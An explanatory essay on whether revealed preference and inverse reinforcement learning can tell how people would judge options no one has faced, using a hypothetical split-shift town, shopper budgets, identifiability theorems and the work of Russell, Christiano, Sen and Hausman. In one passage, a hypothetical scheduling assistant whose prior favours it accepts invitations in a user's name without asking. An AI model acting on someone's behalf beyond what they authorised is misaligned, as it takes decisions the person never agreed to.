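# Can observed behavior show how people would judge options no one has faced?

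## The question and the argument behind it

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often infer people's preferences from their behavior. Economists call this revealed preference, and AI researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. The method works best where people face the same sorts of choice repeatedly, and researchers still disagree about whether it also works for choices nobody has faced. A mild form of the problem is old, since every new product raises it. The problem is more pressing with machines that can search enormous numbers of possible plans, because such a machine may choose a plan that no one has ever had the chance to accept or refuse.

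A hypothetical town of 40,000 people has high rents and bad traffic. A planning system searching for improvements proposes that half the households get up at six in the morning and the other half at six in the evening. Each school, clinic, office and bus would serve both halves in turn, so the town would need roughly half as many, and builders would put flats on the freed land. Rents would fall by a third, and the average trip to work would drop from forty minutes to fifteen. Families would stay together in the same half, and bright street lamps would make up for some of the missing sun.

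Suppose the system's designers have ten years of records of where the townspeople moved, what they bought, and which jobs they took and left. The records include nothing people said. What could anyone learn from these records about whether people would want the plan?

Past behavior can show quite a lot about how people would judge parts of the plan. Some people paid more rent to live nearer to work, which lets us estimate what twenty-five minutes a day are worth to them. Some took night jobs for extra pay, but they all did so in a town that slept at night, with the shops shut and their friends in bed. The extra pay may have made up for the dark or for being out of step with everybody else, and in the records the two always occurred together. The plan would separate them, because half the town would be up at night. If people minded the dark, the night half will be miserable, but if they minded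 the isolation, it may be fine. And in ten years nobody had the chance to give up a day that the whole town shares, or to pay to keep it, because every option included one.

### The terms

An *option* is anything a person or machine could choose: an action, a product, a law, or a whole plan with its consequences. An *unprecedented option*, such as the split town, is one that nobody in the observed record had available, even if its parts are familiar. *Observed behavior* is a record of what people did. It excludes what they said, which counts as a separate source.

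A *verdict* is the judgment, for or against, that a person would give on an option once they understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". A verdict is an evaluation of this kind, usually comparing the option with the status quo, whereas a choice is an observable event. People can have verdicts on options they will never get to choose, and they sometimes choose what they would judge against.

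A *value function* is a rule that gives every option a number, higher for better. When it scores single steps, researchers call it a reward function. An *optimizer* is a system that searches many options and picks the one its value function scores highest. A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation, and any record of behavior is only a sample from it. Such a record is therefore incomplete evidence of how people would judge an option no one has faced. It leaves out situations that never arose, and even a complete policy would show only what people do, which may differ from what they want.

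*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behavior, given an assumption about how the reward leads to the actions. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers who have written about where the method goes wrong, use the example of a car. The observer starts with a list of states (the car's possible positions and orientations), a list of actions (the signals that can go to its controls), and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The observer also has a recording of an expert driver's states and actions, and assumes that the driver acts well, or nearly well, by some reward function. The task is to find that function. Engineers can write down the rule of motion for a car but not for a town, so a system would have to learn the town's rule. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will happen, including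 what would follow from an action not yet taken. A system would use its world model to predict what the split town would be like to live in, and its value function to evaluate how good that would be.

### Three kinds of novelty

The split town is new in several ways at once, and they differ in how far the records can help.

Part of the plan is only a *new mix* of features that people have already traded off. Nobody in the town has had both a fifteen-minute trip to work and rent a third below today's, but people have chosen between flats that differed in rent and between flats that differed in distance from work. To use those choices to predict how people would judge the new mix, an observer has to assume that a short trip is worth about as much to someone with low rent as to someone with high rent. This assumption is modest but may be false, and an observer can check it on other mixes in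 the same records.

The shared day is an *untested feature*, meaning that it never varied among the observed options. One resident might be willing to give up half her income to keep it and her neighbor nothing, yet the two would have acted alike for all ten years. Even a century of records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. Night work is a similar case. There, two features varied, but always together.

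Other consequences involve a *missing concept*, one that people have not yet formed. These are hard to illustrate because any illustration uses concepts that already exist. An approximate example is the town forty years on, when two populations walk the same streets and sit at the same desks but hardly ever meet. Neither "neighbors" nor "strangers" seems to describe their relation, which people might come to treasure or hate. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, has this sort of case in mind when he asks that a value-learning machine keep reasoning about morality as people would, through "situations we can't currently imagine".

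A missing concept may be a worse problem than missing data. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready-made. If so, there may be no verdict on the two populations until somebody has thought the matter through, and the same person might reach different verdicts depending on how they came to understand it. The phrase "once they understood it" would then matter a great deal in the definition of a verdict.

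### The argument in premises

The case against relying on behavior alone runs like this:

1. Observed behavior is choice among options that were available to people and that they noticed.
2. Such choices bear on other options only through a theory that links the two.
3. The behavior does not fix that theory: several theories fit the whole record and yield different verdicts on the other options.
4. A strong optimizer will consider such other options.
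5. So behavior alone does not settle the verdicts on them.

Premise 1 looks obvious, but observers can overlook it. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly believes someone could have taken an action may conclude that the person puts a high value on not taking it. Nobody in the example has ever moved to a split town, but it would be a mistake to infer that they all dislike the idea. What people know matters as much as what they can do. If someone who wants coffee walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes full knowledge will infer that they wanted a walk.

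Premise 2 is more about logic than about people. Maria's choice of the flat by the station implies nothing about any other flat unless we add an assumption, such as "Maria takes what she likes best, and what she likes in a flat is a short trip to work". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say economists and AI researchers usually assume that each person has a utility function, which assigns a single number to every outcome, and acts to maximize its expected value, perhaps with some random error. They think this is a poor theory of human beings, who depart from it in systematic ways. But their criticism doesn't refute premise 2, because a better theory would still be an assumption added to the observed behavior.

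The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A quantity is *identifiable* when no two different values of it would fit unlimited data equally well. The worth of a shared day is not identifiable from the town's records. The same problem can arise even when no feature is untested. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a commenter called jessicata gives an example with nothing new in it. People may like apples, or they may not like them but have some irrationality that makes them act as if they did. The behavior is the same in both cases, so no amount of it can show which explanation is true. Most of us are confident that people like apples, and we have good reason to be, but that reason doesn't come from the record of who ate what.

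A learner can miss the answer even when the record of behavior contains it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that concludes this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 percent of the time. But if the person were offered a new option, a machine that does the boring work and delivers the goal tomorrow, the same mistake would lead the program to predict that they would refuse it, when they would eagerly accept.

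The clause about different verdicts in premise 3 matters because theories can differ and still give the same answer about a particular plan. For example, almost no sensible reading of the ten years would imply that people would welcome a plan to cut off the town's drinking water, even though nobody had ever proposed one. So behavior can still be informative about some new plans. The argument applies only to plans on which the surviving theories disagree, and the split town looks like one of them.

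As for premise 4, a family looking for a home sees perhaps a dozen places, while an optimizer may score millions of plans and pick by score, whether or not anyone has lived that way before. How strongly this favors unfamiliar plans is a separate question. The conclusion concerns only behavior, and leaves open whether people's words would better show how they would judge such options.

Three replies have some support, and each disputes a different premise. One appeals to rich world models and denies premise 4 in the sense that matters. It holds that the plan is new but has familiar consequences. A system that could predict life in the split town hour by hour could describe it in terms of sleep, noise, rent and company, which people have chosen among for as long as there have been towns.

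Another reply challenges premise 1 by appealing to *norms*, which are shared rules about what people may or must do. People uphold norms by complying with them, reproaching those who break them, or making amends. The records of behavior include queues, apologies, angry looks and returned wallets as well as purchases. Such conduct is evidence of rules, and a rule can cover cases nobody has faced yet.

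The remaining reply uses counterfactual reasoning to predict how a person would respond if someone showed them the plan and they understood it. Its proponents doubt premise 3. If a model of how a particular person forms judgments could predict her well across many kinds of situation, it might rule out most rival theories.

The three are competing proposals for the theory that premise 2 requires, so none of them challenges the premise. All three conflict with the view that language or *explicit feedback* (a rating, comparison, correction or answer that a person gives to inform the learner) is indispensable. People who hold that view can accept the argument as it is.

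### Why the question matters for AI

The question might have little practical importance if every powerful AI system learned from text. Large language models are first trained on text, whatever further training they get, and text is full of people arguing about things that never happened, such as failed bills, utopias, and inventions that people warned about but nobody built. Someone has very likely written down why a town should keep a common day. A system that learned mainly from video, or from its own trial and error, would lack that source. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, has argued for machines that learn largely from sensory data such as video.

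Steinhardt and Evans list YouTube videos, history books and literature as a large source of data on what people do in "both actual and imagined scenarios". The imagined scenarios come mostly from the books. Films have plots and dialogue, so the hard case is video without speech. Video is also hard to use because it isn't already divided into states and actions. In their example, two co-pilots fly a plane. The frames jump forward in time, and the important action may be a nod or a nudge of the controls. Then someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. An off-the-shelf program for classifying actions has a built-in answer to whether the blow is evidence of what he values. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm cannot learn a better answer from the footage, because the mental processes that connect a person's rewards to his movements never appear on film.

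### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. This is the last of three principles for safe machines that he put forward in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first two are that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are.

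The preferences Russell means include everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes a passage from the book in which Russell wants machines to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer". A whole life is clearly an unprecedented option, so Russell's machines would need the judgments that, according to the argument, behavior alone cannot reveal.

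Russell, however, uses "behavior" very broadly, to mean any choice between options, including the choice to speak. In a talk partially transcribed in New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), he includes commands, prohibitions, rewards, and the entire written record of humanity, which he describes as people doing things and other people being upset about it. In the assistance game, the framework he favors, a person and a machine act together for the person's benefit. In the basic version, only the person knows what would count as benefit, and they may act deliberately to teach the machine. In this report's terms, much of this is speech or explicit feedback. Whether it should count as behavior is disputed, but someone who accepts Russell's principle in his broad sense can also accept the five-step argument.

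Russell also accepts much of the argument's conclusion. In the same talk he says that there are whole areas where we have no experience and no evidence from human behavior about how people would choose, and that people don't know their own preferences there either. He does not expect cleverer inference to make up for the missing evidence. His machine stays uncertain, avoids disturbing the parts of the world where it can't tell what people want, defers to their requests, and lets them switch it off. Such a machine, given ten years of records and the plan for the split town, would have good reason to ask the townspeople before it changed anyone's hours. They could answer questions about rent at once, but they might have to say that they don't know when asked about the two populations forty years on.

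## From choices to a value function

Economists were drawing conclusions from purchases long before machine learning, and their most cautious method assumes very little about the buyer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from a requirement of consistency instead of a measure of satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she should not later buy the other when she could still afford the first. This rule doesn't explain why she buys what she does, but it limits which future purchases would be consistent with her past ones.

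### A shopper with a new budget

Suppose bread and cheese each cost 1, and a shopper with 8 to spend buys 4 of each. A month later bread still costs 1, cheese costs 2, and she has 12 to spend. Her old basket now costs 4 + 8 = 12, so she can still afford it. If she instead buys 2 loaves and 5 cheeses, which also cost 12, her two choices contradict each other. That basket would have cost only 7 in the first month, so she would have chosen 4 and 4 over 2 and 5 in the first month and the reverse in the second, though she could afford both baskets each time. If she spends all her money, any basket with fewer than 4 loaves leads to the same contradiction, so she must buy at least 4 to be consistent.

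So a single purchase rules out a third of the ways she could spend the new budget, without our having to guess her appetite. Any of the remaining options would fit that purchase, including 4 loaves and 4 cheeses again, or 12 loaves and no cheese.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that, for any finite list of prices and chosen baskets, the shopper could have been maximizing some value function unless her choices run in a circle (A over B, B over C, then C over a cheaper A). His proof constructs one such function. Many others usually fit the same choices, but they differ in how they rank baskets she has never had to choose between. In 1982 Hal Varian turned the theorem into a practical method for finding every basket that would be consistent with a record of purchases and a new set of prices. The method gives a range rather than a single basket because Varian added no further assumptions about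 what people like.

Now suppose the shop starts selling olives, at 1 a jar. She could spend her whole 12 on olives or buy none without contradicting her past choices, because she has never turned olives down. The earlier bound on bread no longer holds either. She could buy 2 jars of olives, 5 cheeses and no bread, because she couldn't have rejected a basket with olives in the first month. To keep the bound, an economist has to assume that olives don't change how she trades bread against cheese. Economists who forecast demand for new products usually assume more, and treat the product as a bundle of familiar features.

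### Choices with noise

Real shoppers are less consistent than this. Someone may take the bus on Monday and the tram on Tuesday for no reason she could name, and one such reversal is enough to break Samuelson's rule. Most researchers therefore use a model in which people only tend to choose what they value more:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(B) − V(A)))

Here V is the value function and P is the probability that the person picks A over B. She picks A half the time if the two are worth the same, 73 percent of the time if A is worth 1 more, and 95 percent of the time if A is worth 3 more. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

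Only differences in value enter the formula, so adding 100 to the value of every option changes nothing. An observer can also use the formula to infer those differences from choices. Someone who takes A over B three times out of four must value A about 1.1 more than B. If she always took A, her choices would reveal only that she prefers it, not by how much. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that people's noisy comparisons can leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. This advantage depends on the strong assumption that people make mistakes at exactly the rate given by the formula.

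In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir combined this model of choice with Bayesian statistics in a method called Bayesian IRL. The learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before it sees any data. It then works out how likely the observed choices would have been under each candidate, multiplies that by the candidate's prior probability, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the *posterior*.

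Suppose Maria either values each hour saved at 1 or doesn't care about saving time, and the learner starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half. She then picks a plan that saves 3 hours over a plan that saves 1. Someone who values saving time would do this 88 percent of the time, and someone indifferent would do it half the time, so the probability that Maria values saving time rises to 64 percent. After five such choices, it reaches 94 percent.

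A driver or a chess player chooses one step at a time rather than choosing between finished outcomes. For them, the model replaces V with the value of an action, which is the reward it brings now plus the reward the agent can expect later if it keeps acting well. The rest of the procedure is the same.

### A weight that cancels

Suppose Maria now has a software assistant that proposes plans for her week. The learner models her values as

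V = hours saved − k·c

where c is 1 if the plan acts in someone's name without asking, for instance by accepting invitations on Maria's behalf, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight k is how much she minds this, measured in hours.

Every plan she has chosen or refused so far had c = 0. The term k·c is therefore zero for all of them, and V(A) − V(B) is just the difference in hours, whatever the value of k. The observed choices are as likely under k = 0 as under k = 50, so the posterior on k equals the prior, however many such choices the learner observes.

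The assistant's search now finds a plan that saves 10 hours and has c = 1, so its value is 10 − k. A familiar plan that saves 3 hours has value 3. The new plan is better only if k is below 7, and no amount of this data will show whether it is.

A Bayesian program will still give an answer, which comes from its prior. Suppose one engineer considers every k from 0 to 20 equally likely. The average k is then 10, the new plan has an expected value of 0, and the program sticks with the familiar one. Another engineer uses a common prior, the exponential distribution, with an average of 5. The new plan now has an expected value of 5, and the program accepts invitations in Maria's name. Both programs learned from the same record and predict her past choices equally well.

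The posterior on k can change if the prior links k to something the data do give evidence about. For example, an engineer might believe that people who value their time highly tend to care less about being asked. Evidence about how much Maria values her time would then shift the estimate of k, but only because of the engineer's belief, which cannot be tested using her choices. The fact that nobody has offered such plans may also be evidence about k, if people have refused or forbidden them before.

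The shared day in the split town's records cancels in the same way, because it adds the same value to both sides of every comparison.

Night work is different because the record shows its total burden. Suppose people in the town take night jobs once the extra pay passes about $600 a month. Then the dark and the isolation together are about as bad for them as losing $600 a month. The plan would leave the night half with the dark but spare them most of the isolation, so the remaining burden could be anywhere from nothing to $600, provided nobody enjoys either one. This is a usable bound, like the shopper's 4 loaves. Estimating where the burden falls in that range requires an assumption about how to divide the $600 between the dark and the isolation.

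### What more environments can reveal

The observer could remove some of this ambiguity by arranging different choices. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish this kind of ambiguity from the kind no experiment can remove, which they call *representational* unidentifiability. For example, people behave the same whether we count their rewards in dollars or cents, or add the same amount to the reward in every situation, so the observer can never recover the units or the baseline, and doesn't need to. Amin and Singh also include total indifference, because an agent that cares about nothing may act in any way, including the way we observed.

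*Experimental* unidentifiability is the more serious kind. It arises when two different sets of wants would produce the same behavior in the observed environment. Amin and Singh use a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like square y, though less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another, the agent goes to y, which is at most 4 steps away, instead of x, which is at least 11.

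Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can recover the whole reward function, up to units, in few experiments. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, by staying in one or moving to the other, and keeps the preferred states until only the best is left. The same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter varies the odds to find the point where the agent switches, which gives the state's value. One experiment can test all the states at once, so measuring 1,000 states to within one percent would take fewer than thirty experiments.

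The paper also reports simulations of a weaker experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the others were worth nothing. Even with the best single maze found, the inferred reward of at least one square was off by more than 5.

By this standard, the assistant could easily resolve the uncertainty about k. It could offer Maria the 10-hour plan alongside the 3-hour plan, and apart from noise, her choice would show whether k is below 7. A few more offers with different numbers of hours would be enough to estimate k closely. But Maria would then have faced the plan, so it would no longer be unprecedented. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of states and an experimenter who can offer the agent any of them. For the split town, that would mean letting residents choose between living in it and a lottery over other lives, and someone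 with ten years of records cannot do that.

Amin and Singh then worked with Nan Jiang on *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which drops the assumption that the learner picks the tasks. They say earlier work aimed to copy good behavior in the environments shown, not to generalize to new tasks. In their version, tasks keep arriving, possibly chosen by an adversary, and whenever the machine acts badly, the person demonstrates what she would have done. They prove a limit on how many mistakes the machine can make. This is reassuring for an assistant that sorts email, but less so for a machine that could reorganize a town by mistake.

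### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues ask which reward functions a learner still cannot tell apart when it has unlimited data of a given kind from a fixed environment. Two changes to a reward function matter most here because neither affects what a noisy but sensible agent does.

One is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves. A commuter might get 5 points on reaching the station and lose 5 on leaving it. Ignoring an adjustment for discounting (giving later rewards less weight), the points cancel over the journey, so she travels as before.

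The other change moves reward among the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a bus is on time half the time. A commuter who gets 4 points for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late expects 2 points from the ride. A second commuter, who prefers to be late and gets 0 points for arriving on time and 4 for arriving late, also expects 2 points, so she takes this bus exactly as often as the first.

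| What the learner observes | What stays open with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Everything a perfect agent would do in every situation | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Everything a noisy agent would do in every situation | Potential shaping, and moving reward among the results of one action |
| A record of what the noisy agent actually did | Those two changes, and the reward of anything it had no way to reach |
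| A person's noisy comparisons of any two possible stretches of behavior | The reward of steps that cannot happen |

The third row is closest to the town's records, and its reward for what the agent could not reach is k in another form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends a similar result to environments that may have infinitely many states or actions. There too, an expert's behavior determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places the expert never goes. Explicit feedback, in the last row, leaves much less undetermined, but the person still compares only things that can happen in the present environment.

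Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. If a machine will act in the same environment where it observed people, most of the ambiguity is harmless, because all the reward functions that fit the observed choices lead to the same behavior there. For example, someone planning bus trips for the commuter can use either account of what she wants.

Suppose the bus company then fixes its timetable and every bus arrives on time. The ride is now worth 4 under one account and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises wherever the consequences of an action change. For any value you choose, some reward function fits all the old behavior and gives the action that value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two reward functions are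 on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, the greatest distance possible. If the new environment differs from the old one in even a single state, some of the reward functions that fit the data are at distance 1 from each other. The same happens if the machine discounts the future at a slightly different rate from the person it watched.

These worst cases show that a bad reward function can fit the data, not that a sensible learner would choose it. They also depend on letting reward vary freely with every combination of situation, action and outcome, so that being on time by bus and being on time by tram count as unrelated goods. Most of us would assume that punctuality matters about equally on either. An observer who assumes this and sees the commuter pick a reliable tram over an unreliable bus can rule out the account on which she likes being late. Skalse and colleagues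 note that the strong result disappears for simpler reward functions that ignore the outcome of a step. So an inferred reward can carry over to new conditions, but this depends heavily on assumptions about what people's wants have in common.

### Carrying an inferred reward to a new environment

Several recent theorems use such assumptions to reach more hopeful conclusions. An older result shows why the assumptions are needed. *Apprenticeship learning*, a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, describes behavior by how often it produces features such as sharp turns or lane changes. A machine that matches an expert's totals for these features will do as well as the expert. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the methods that economists and AI researchers use, points out that matching the totals doesn't determine how much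 the expert cares about each feature. So a machine can copy a driver well even if it can't predict what she would do on a road unlike any she has driven.

One way to find out what an expert wants is to watch them under different conditions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on work since 2021, that as few as two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently in how actions lead to results. For example, if a new bus timetable removes one commuter's reason to ride but not another's, the two will behave differently. The proofs assume that the expert follows a known model of noisy choice and wants the same things in both environments.

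*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a single move from one setting to another, such as from a test track to city streets. It bounds how much worse a machine will do in the new setting than if it had known the true reward. The guarantee has two requirements that bear on the split town. First, the analyst has to pick a reward function by convention, for instance by fixing the average reward in each situation, because many reward functions fit the expert's behavior. Two conventions can give the same result for the test track but different results for the streets. Second, the data must cover what the machine will do after the move. The paper measures coverage by dividing how often the machine visits a situation after the move by how often that situation occurs in the data. If the machine spends 10 percent of its time in situations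 that make up 0.1 percent of the data, the ratio is 100 and the guarantee is weak. If the data contain no such situations, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Villin and colleagues state the limit most directly. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Maria's case, and the learner chooses which of several environments to watch the expert in. They prove that the loss in any new environment is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from weights, or combinations of weights, that none of the available environments reveals. It depends on how much those weights matter for good behavior in the new environment and how large they could be, so watching the expert more in the same environments does not reduce it. In Maria's case, k is such a weight. If she chooses wrongly, she loses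 the difference between k and 7, so the possible loss grows with the largest k we are willing to consider.

Their experiments show how much the variety of environments can matter. In one, the learner saw 100 demonstrations and then had to act in 1,000 new environments. Its worst loss was about six times as large when all the demonstrations came from one environment as when it chose among ten diverse ones (18.2 against 2.9 on their scale). In another, the learner could choose among 100 mazes, and it often picked mazes whose goals the expert could not reach. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the other squares were all worth the same. In both experiments, however, the "expert" was a program that followed the assumed model of choice exactly, which people are unlikely to do. The results therefore show only what such a learner can do when its assumptions hold.

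### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Skalse and Abate work out how far a person's behavior can depart from the assumed model before the inference fails. Under the noisy-choice model, the learner can be wrong about how noisy her choices are. If she is more careless than the learner assumes, it will misjudge how strong her preferences are but still rank policies in the right order. No other kind of error is guaranteed to preserve the full ranking. If the learner needs only the best policy, it can tolerate more kinds of error, as long as she takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. If the learner assumes that she chooses perfectly, any departure from that assumption can make the inference fail.

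Small errors in the model can also have large effects. If Maria values A at 0.01 more than B, she picks it 50.25 percent of the time, and if she values it at 0.01 less, 49.75 percent. A slight flaw in the model is enough to make a learner confuse the two cases and infer the reverse of her preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward has this weakness. The mistake hardly matters in the original choice, because her preference is so slight. It could matter more if an optimizer goes as far as it can in the inferred direction.

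The learner also needs to know what V measures. Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a car. In the first it speeds toward a brick wall, and in the second it escapes a crash with a scrape. People who judge clips by the rewards collected so far should prefer the first, because the scrape lowers the total and the first clip ends before the crash, while people who judge the quality of the driving should prefer the second. Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a simple driving-like grid game and found that the quality of decisions predicted their answers better than the sum of rewards, which most researchers had assumed people use. They also prove that ideal data let a learner recover a reward function that recommends the right behavior if people judge the quality of decisions, but not always if people add up rewards. The people in the experiment compared clips explicitly,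 but someone who watches behavior also has to assume what people's choices reflect.

Discounting limits what a learner can infer from choices, even when the learner has the right model. Psychologists have found that people often discount *hyperbolically*, giving extra weight to the immediate present. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who buys a gym membership because the later benefits seem worth the effort, but goes home without exercising when it is time to make that effort. They prove that even unlimited observation of such a person generally doesn't determine which policy would be best by her own reward function. Whether her mistake was buying the membership or going home is a separate question.

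### What choices do settle

The case for learning from choices is strongest when a plan is only a new mix of familiar features. Suppose the town's records show that shortening Maria's trip to work by 25 minutes is worth about $300 a month to her, and that the cut in rent would save her $400 a month. If these values add up, a plan that offers both is worth about $700 a month to her.

The values of the two advantages may not simply add, so we could give the value function a third term for having both. If nobody had ever had some of both, this term's weight would cancel from every comparison, just as k did. But many people in the town have had both somewhat lower rent and a somewhat shorter trip, and their choices show whether the values add for smaller amounts. A rough estimate is also enough for the verdict, because the extra term would have to be below −$700 before Maria was better off with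 neither advantage, and it is hard to think of a reason why it would be.

This is the case in Villin and colleagues' theorem where the new environment depends only on weights that the observed environments have already revealed. The second term in the loss is then zero, and the remaining error shrinks with more demonstrations. The result holds only if the value function has the right form and includes the right features. Someone who doubts the form can use Varian's method instead and accept a range, as with the shopper and her bread.

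Maria would therefore be better off in the split town if the shared day is worth less than about $700 a month to her, but we can't tell from her choices how much it is worth.

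## Telling wants from mistakes

The difficulties so far come from choices that nobody has seen people make. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that working out what a person wants would still be a wide open problem if an observer knew all of those choices. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". This is easy only compared with the real problem, where most of the table is missing.

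This table covers every plan, including those no one has faced. One row gives Maria's reaction when she first hears about the split town, another her reaction after a month with the engineers' reports, and another what she does after living there for five years. The rows include what she would say, so the table holds far more than observed behavior. Suppose she signs a petition for the plan if the planner begins with the rents, and a petition against it if he begins with the winter evenings. The observer knows both reactions exactly but still has to decide which of them, if either, is her verdict. That requires deciding which of her reactions are mistakes, a problem that would arise even if the plan were familiar.

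The table already predicts everything Maria will do, but Christiano argues that perfect prediction leads only to imitation. That is enough for a machine meant to perform as well as an expert. A machine meant to do better has to depart from what the person would do, and more accurate predictions don't show where to depart. That requires a model of the person's errors, which he calls "the main affair". In narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, people are nearly rational and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that such a model would be enough for designing a city.

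Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available. He may be in denial about the risks, or think he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behavior in a huge range of situations. Most of us would still hesitate to accept it, and would object to an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments, because of what we know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn such knowledge into formal assumptions.

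### Nine days to finish a task

They also ran a small simulation in which the error model changes the answer. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She puts the task off until the last possible day. The observer sees only whether she works or relaxes each day, and tries to infer R.

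One model assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only shrinks the reward. After six days of waiting, the model therefore infers with near certainty that R is less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finishes on the last day, the estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it started, because the model now attributes all nine days to a lot of noise.

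The other model allows that Alice may discount hyperbolically, like the person who bought a gym membership and then went home. An observer using this model never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Suppose on the sixth day someone offers Alice a quiet room with no internet, where she would finish by evening. The rational model implies that she has no use for it, but under the discounting model she might be grateful for it. Using the discounting model to help her also depends on an assumption, though, which is that the pull of the present is a fault in how she pursues her goals, not one of the goals. We could also fit her behavior over the same nine days by supposing that she likes working at the last minute, in which case the quiet room would spoil her fun.

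### Choices depend on beliefs

Many mistakes are false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. They may think it works, have picked up the wrong bottle, or want the side effects. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion about what they would choose if told the facts.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks this problem is fatal to the theory of revealed preference. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he writes that a person may choose y even though she prefers x, because she falsely believes that x is not available. Her choice depends on both her preferences and her beliefs, so an observer cannot infer either one without knowing something about the other. Hausman takes a preference to be a person's ranking of alternatives by everything she considers relevant. He considers it a state of mind that helps cause her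 choices and cannot be defined by them.

Hausman has another objection that bears on new plans. If preferring x to y just means never choosing y when x is available, people can have preferences only among things they get to choose between. But in a game, I may care a great deal about which move you make after mine, though I never get to choose it. Game theorists couldn't describe the game without such preferences. By the same definition, the townspeople would have no preference about the split town until somebody offered it to them. On Hausman's view, they can already have one, although it has never affected anything they did. Some philosophers disagree, including Johanna Thoma, who has defended revealed preference theory.

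The economist Amartya Sen had criticized the theory decades earlier. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that people may follow a moral rule and so behave as if they had preferences other than their own. In *Rational fools* (1977), he used the term "definitional egoism" for describing anyone who chooses consistently, whether a saint or a miser, as maximizing their own utility and therefore self-seeking.

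Sen later gave an example showing that even inconsistent choices need not be mistakes. A dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one. By Samuelson's rule he has contradicted himself, because he chose an apple over nothing and then nothing over an apple. But he left the last apple out of politeness. A learner that treats every inconsistency as an error would mistake his politeness for one and conclude that he needs help getting the last apple.

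Sen and Hausman disagree about whether a person's moral reasons are part of her preferences. Suppose a resident of the split town would volunteer for the night half so that a neighbor with small children can have the day. For Sen, she may be choosing against her preference. Hausman counts her sense of duty as part of her preference because she considers it relevant, though he agrees that the choice may leave her worse off. This report's "verdict" is closer to Hausman's notion. To learn what would be good for her, an observer would need to separate her sense of duty from her other reasons, and couldn't do that from her choice alone.

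### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn the problem into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns wants into actions. False beliefs, haste, forgetfulness and bias all belong to the planner. The person's policy is p applied to R:

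policy = p(R)

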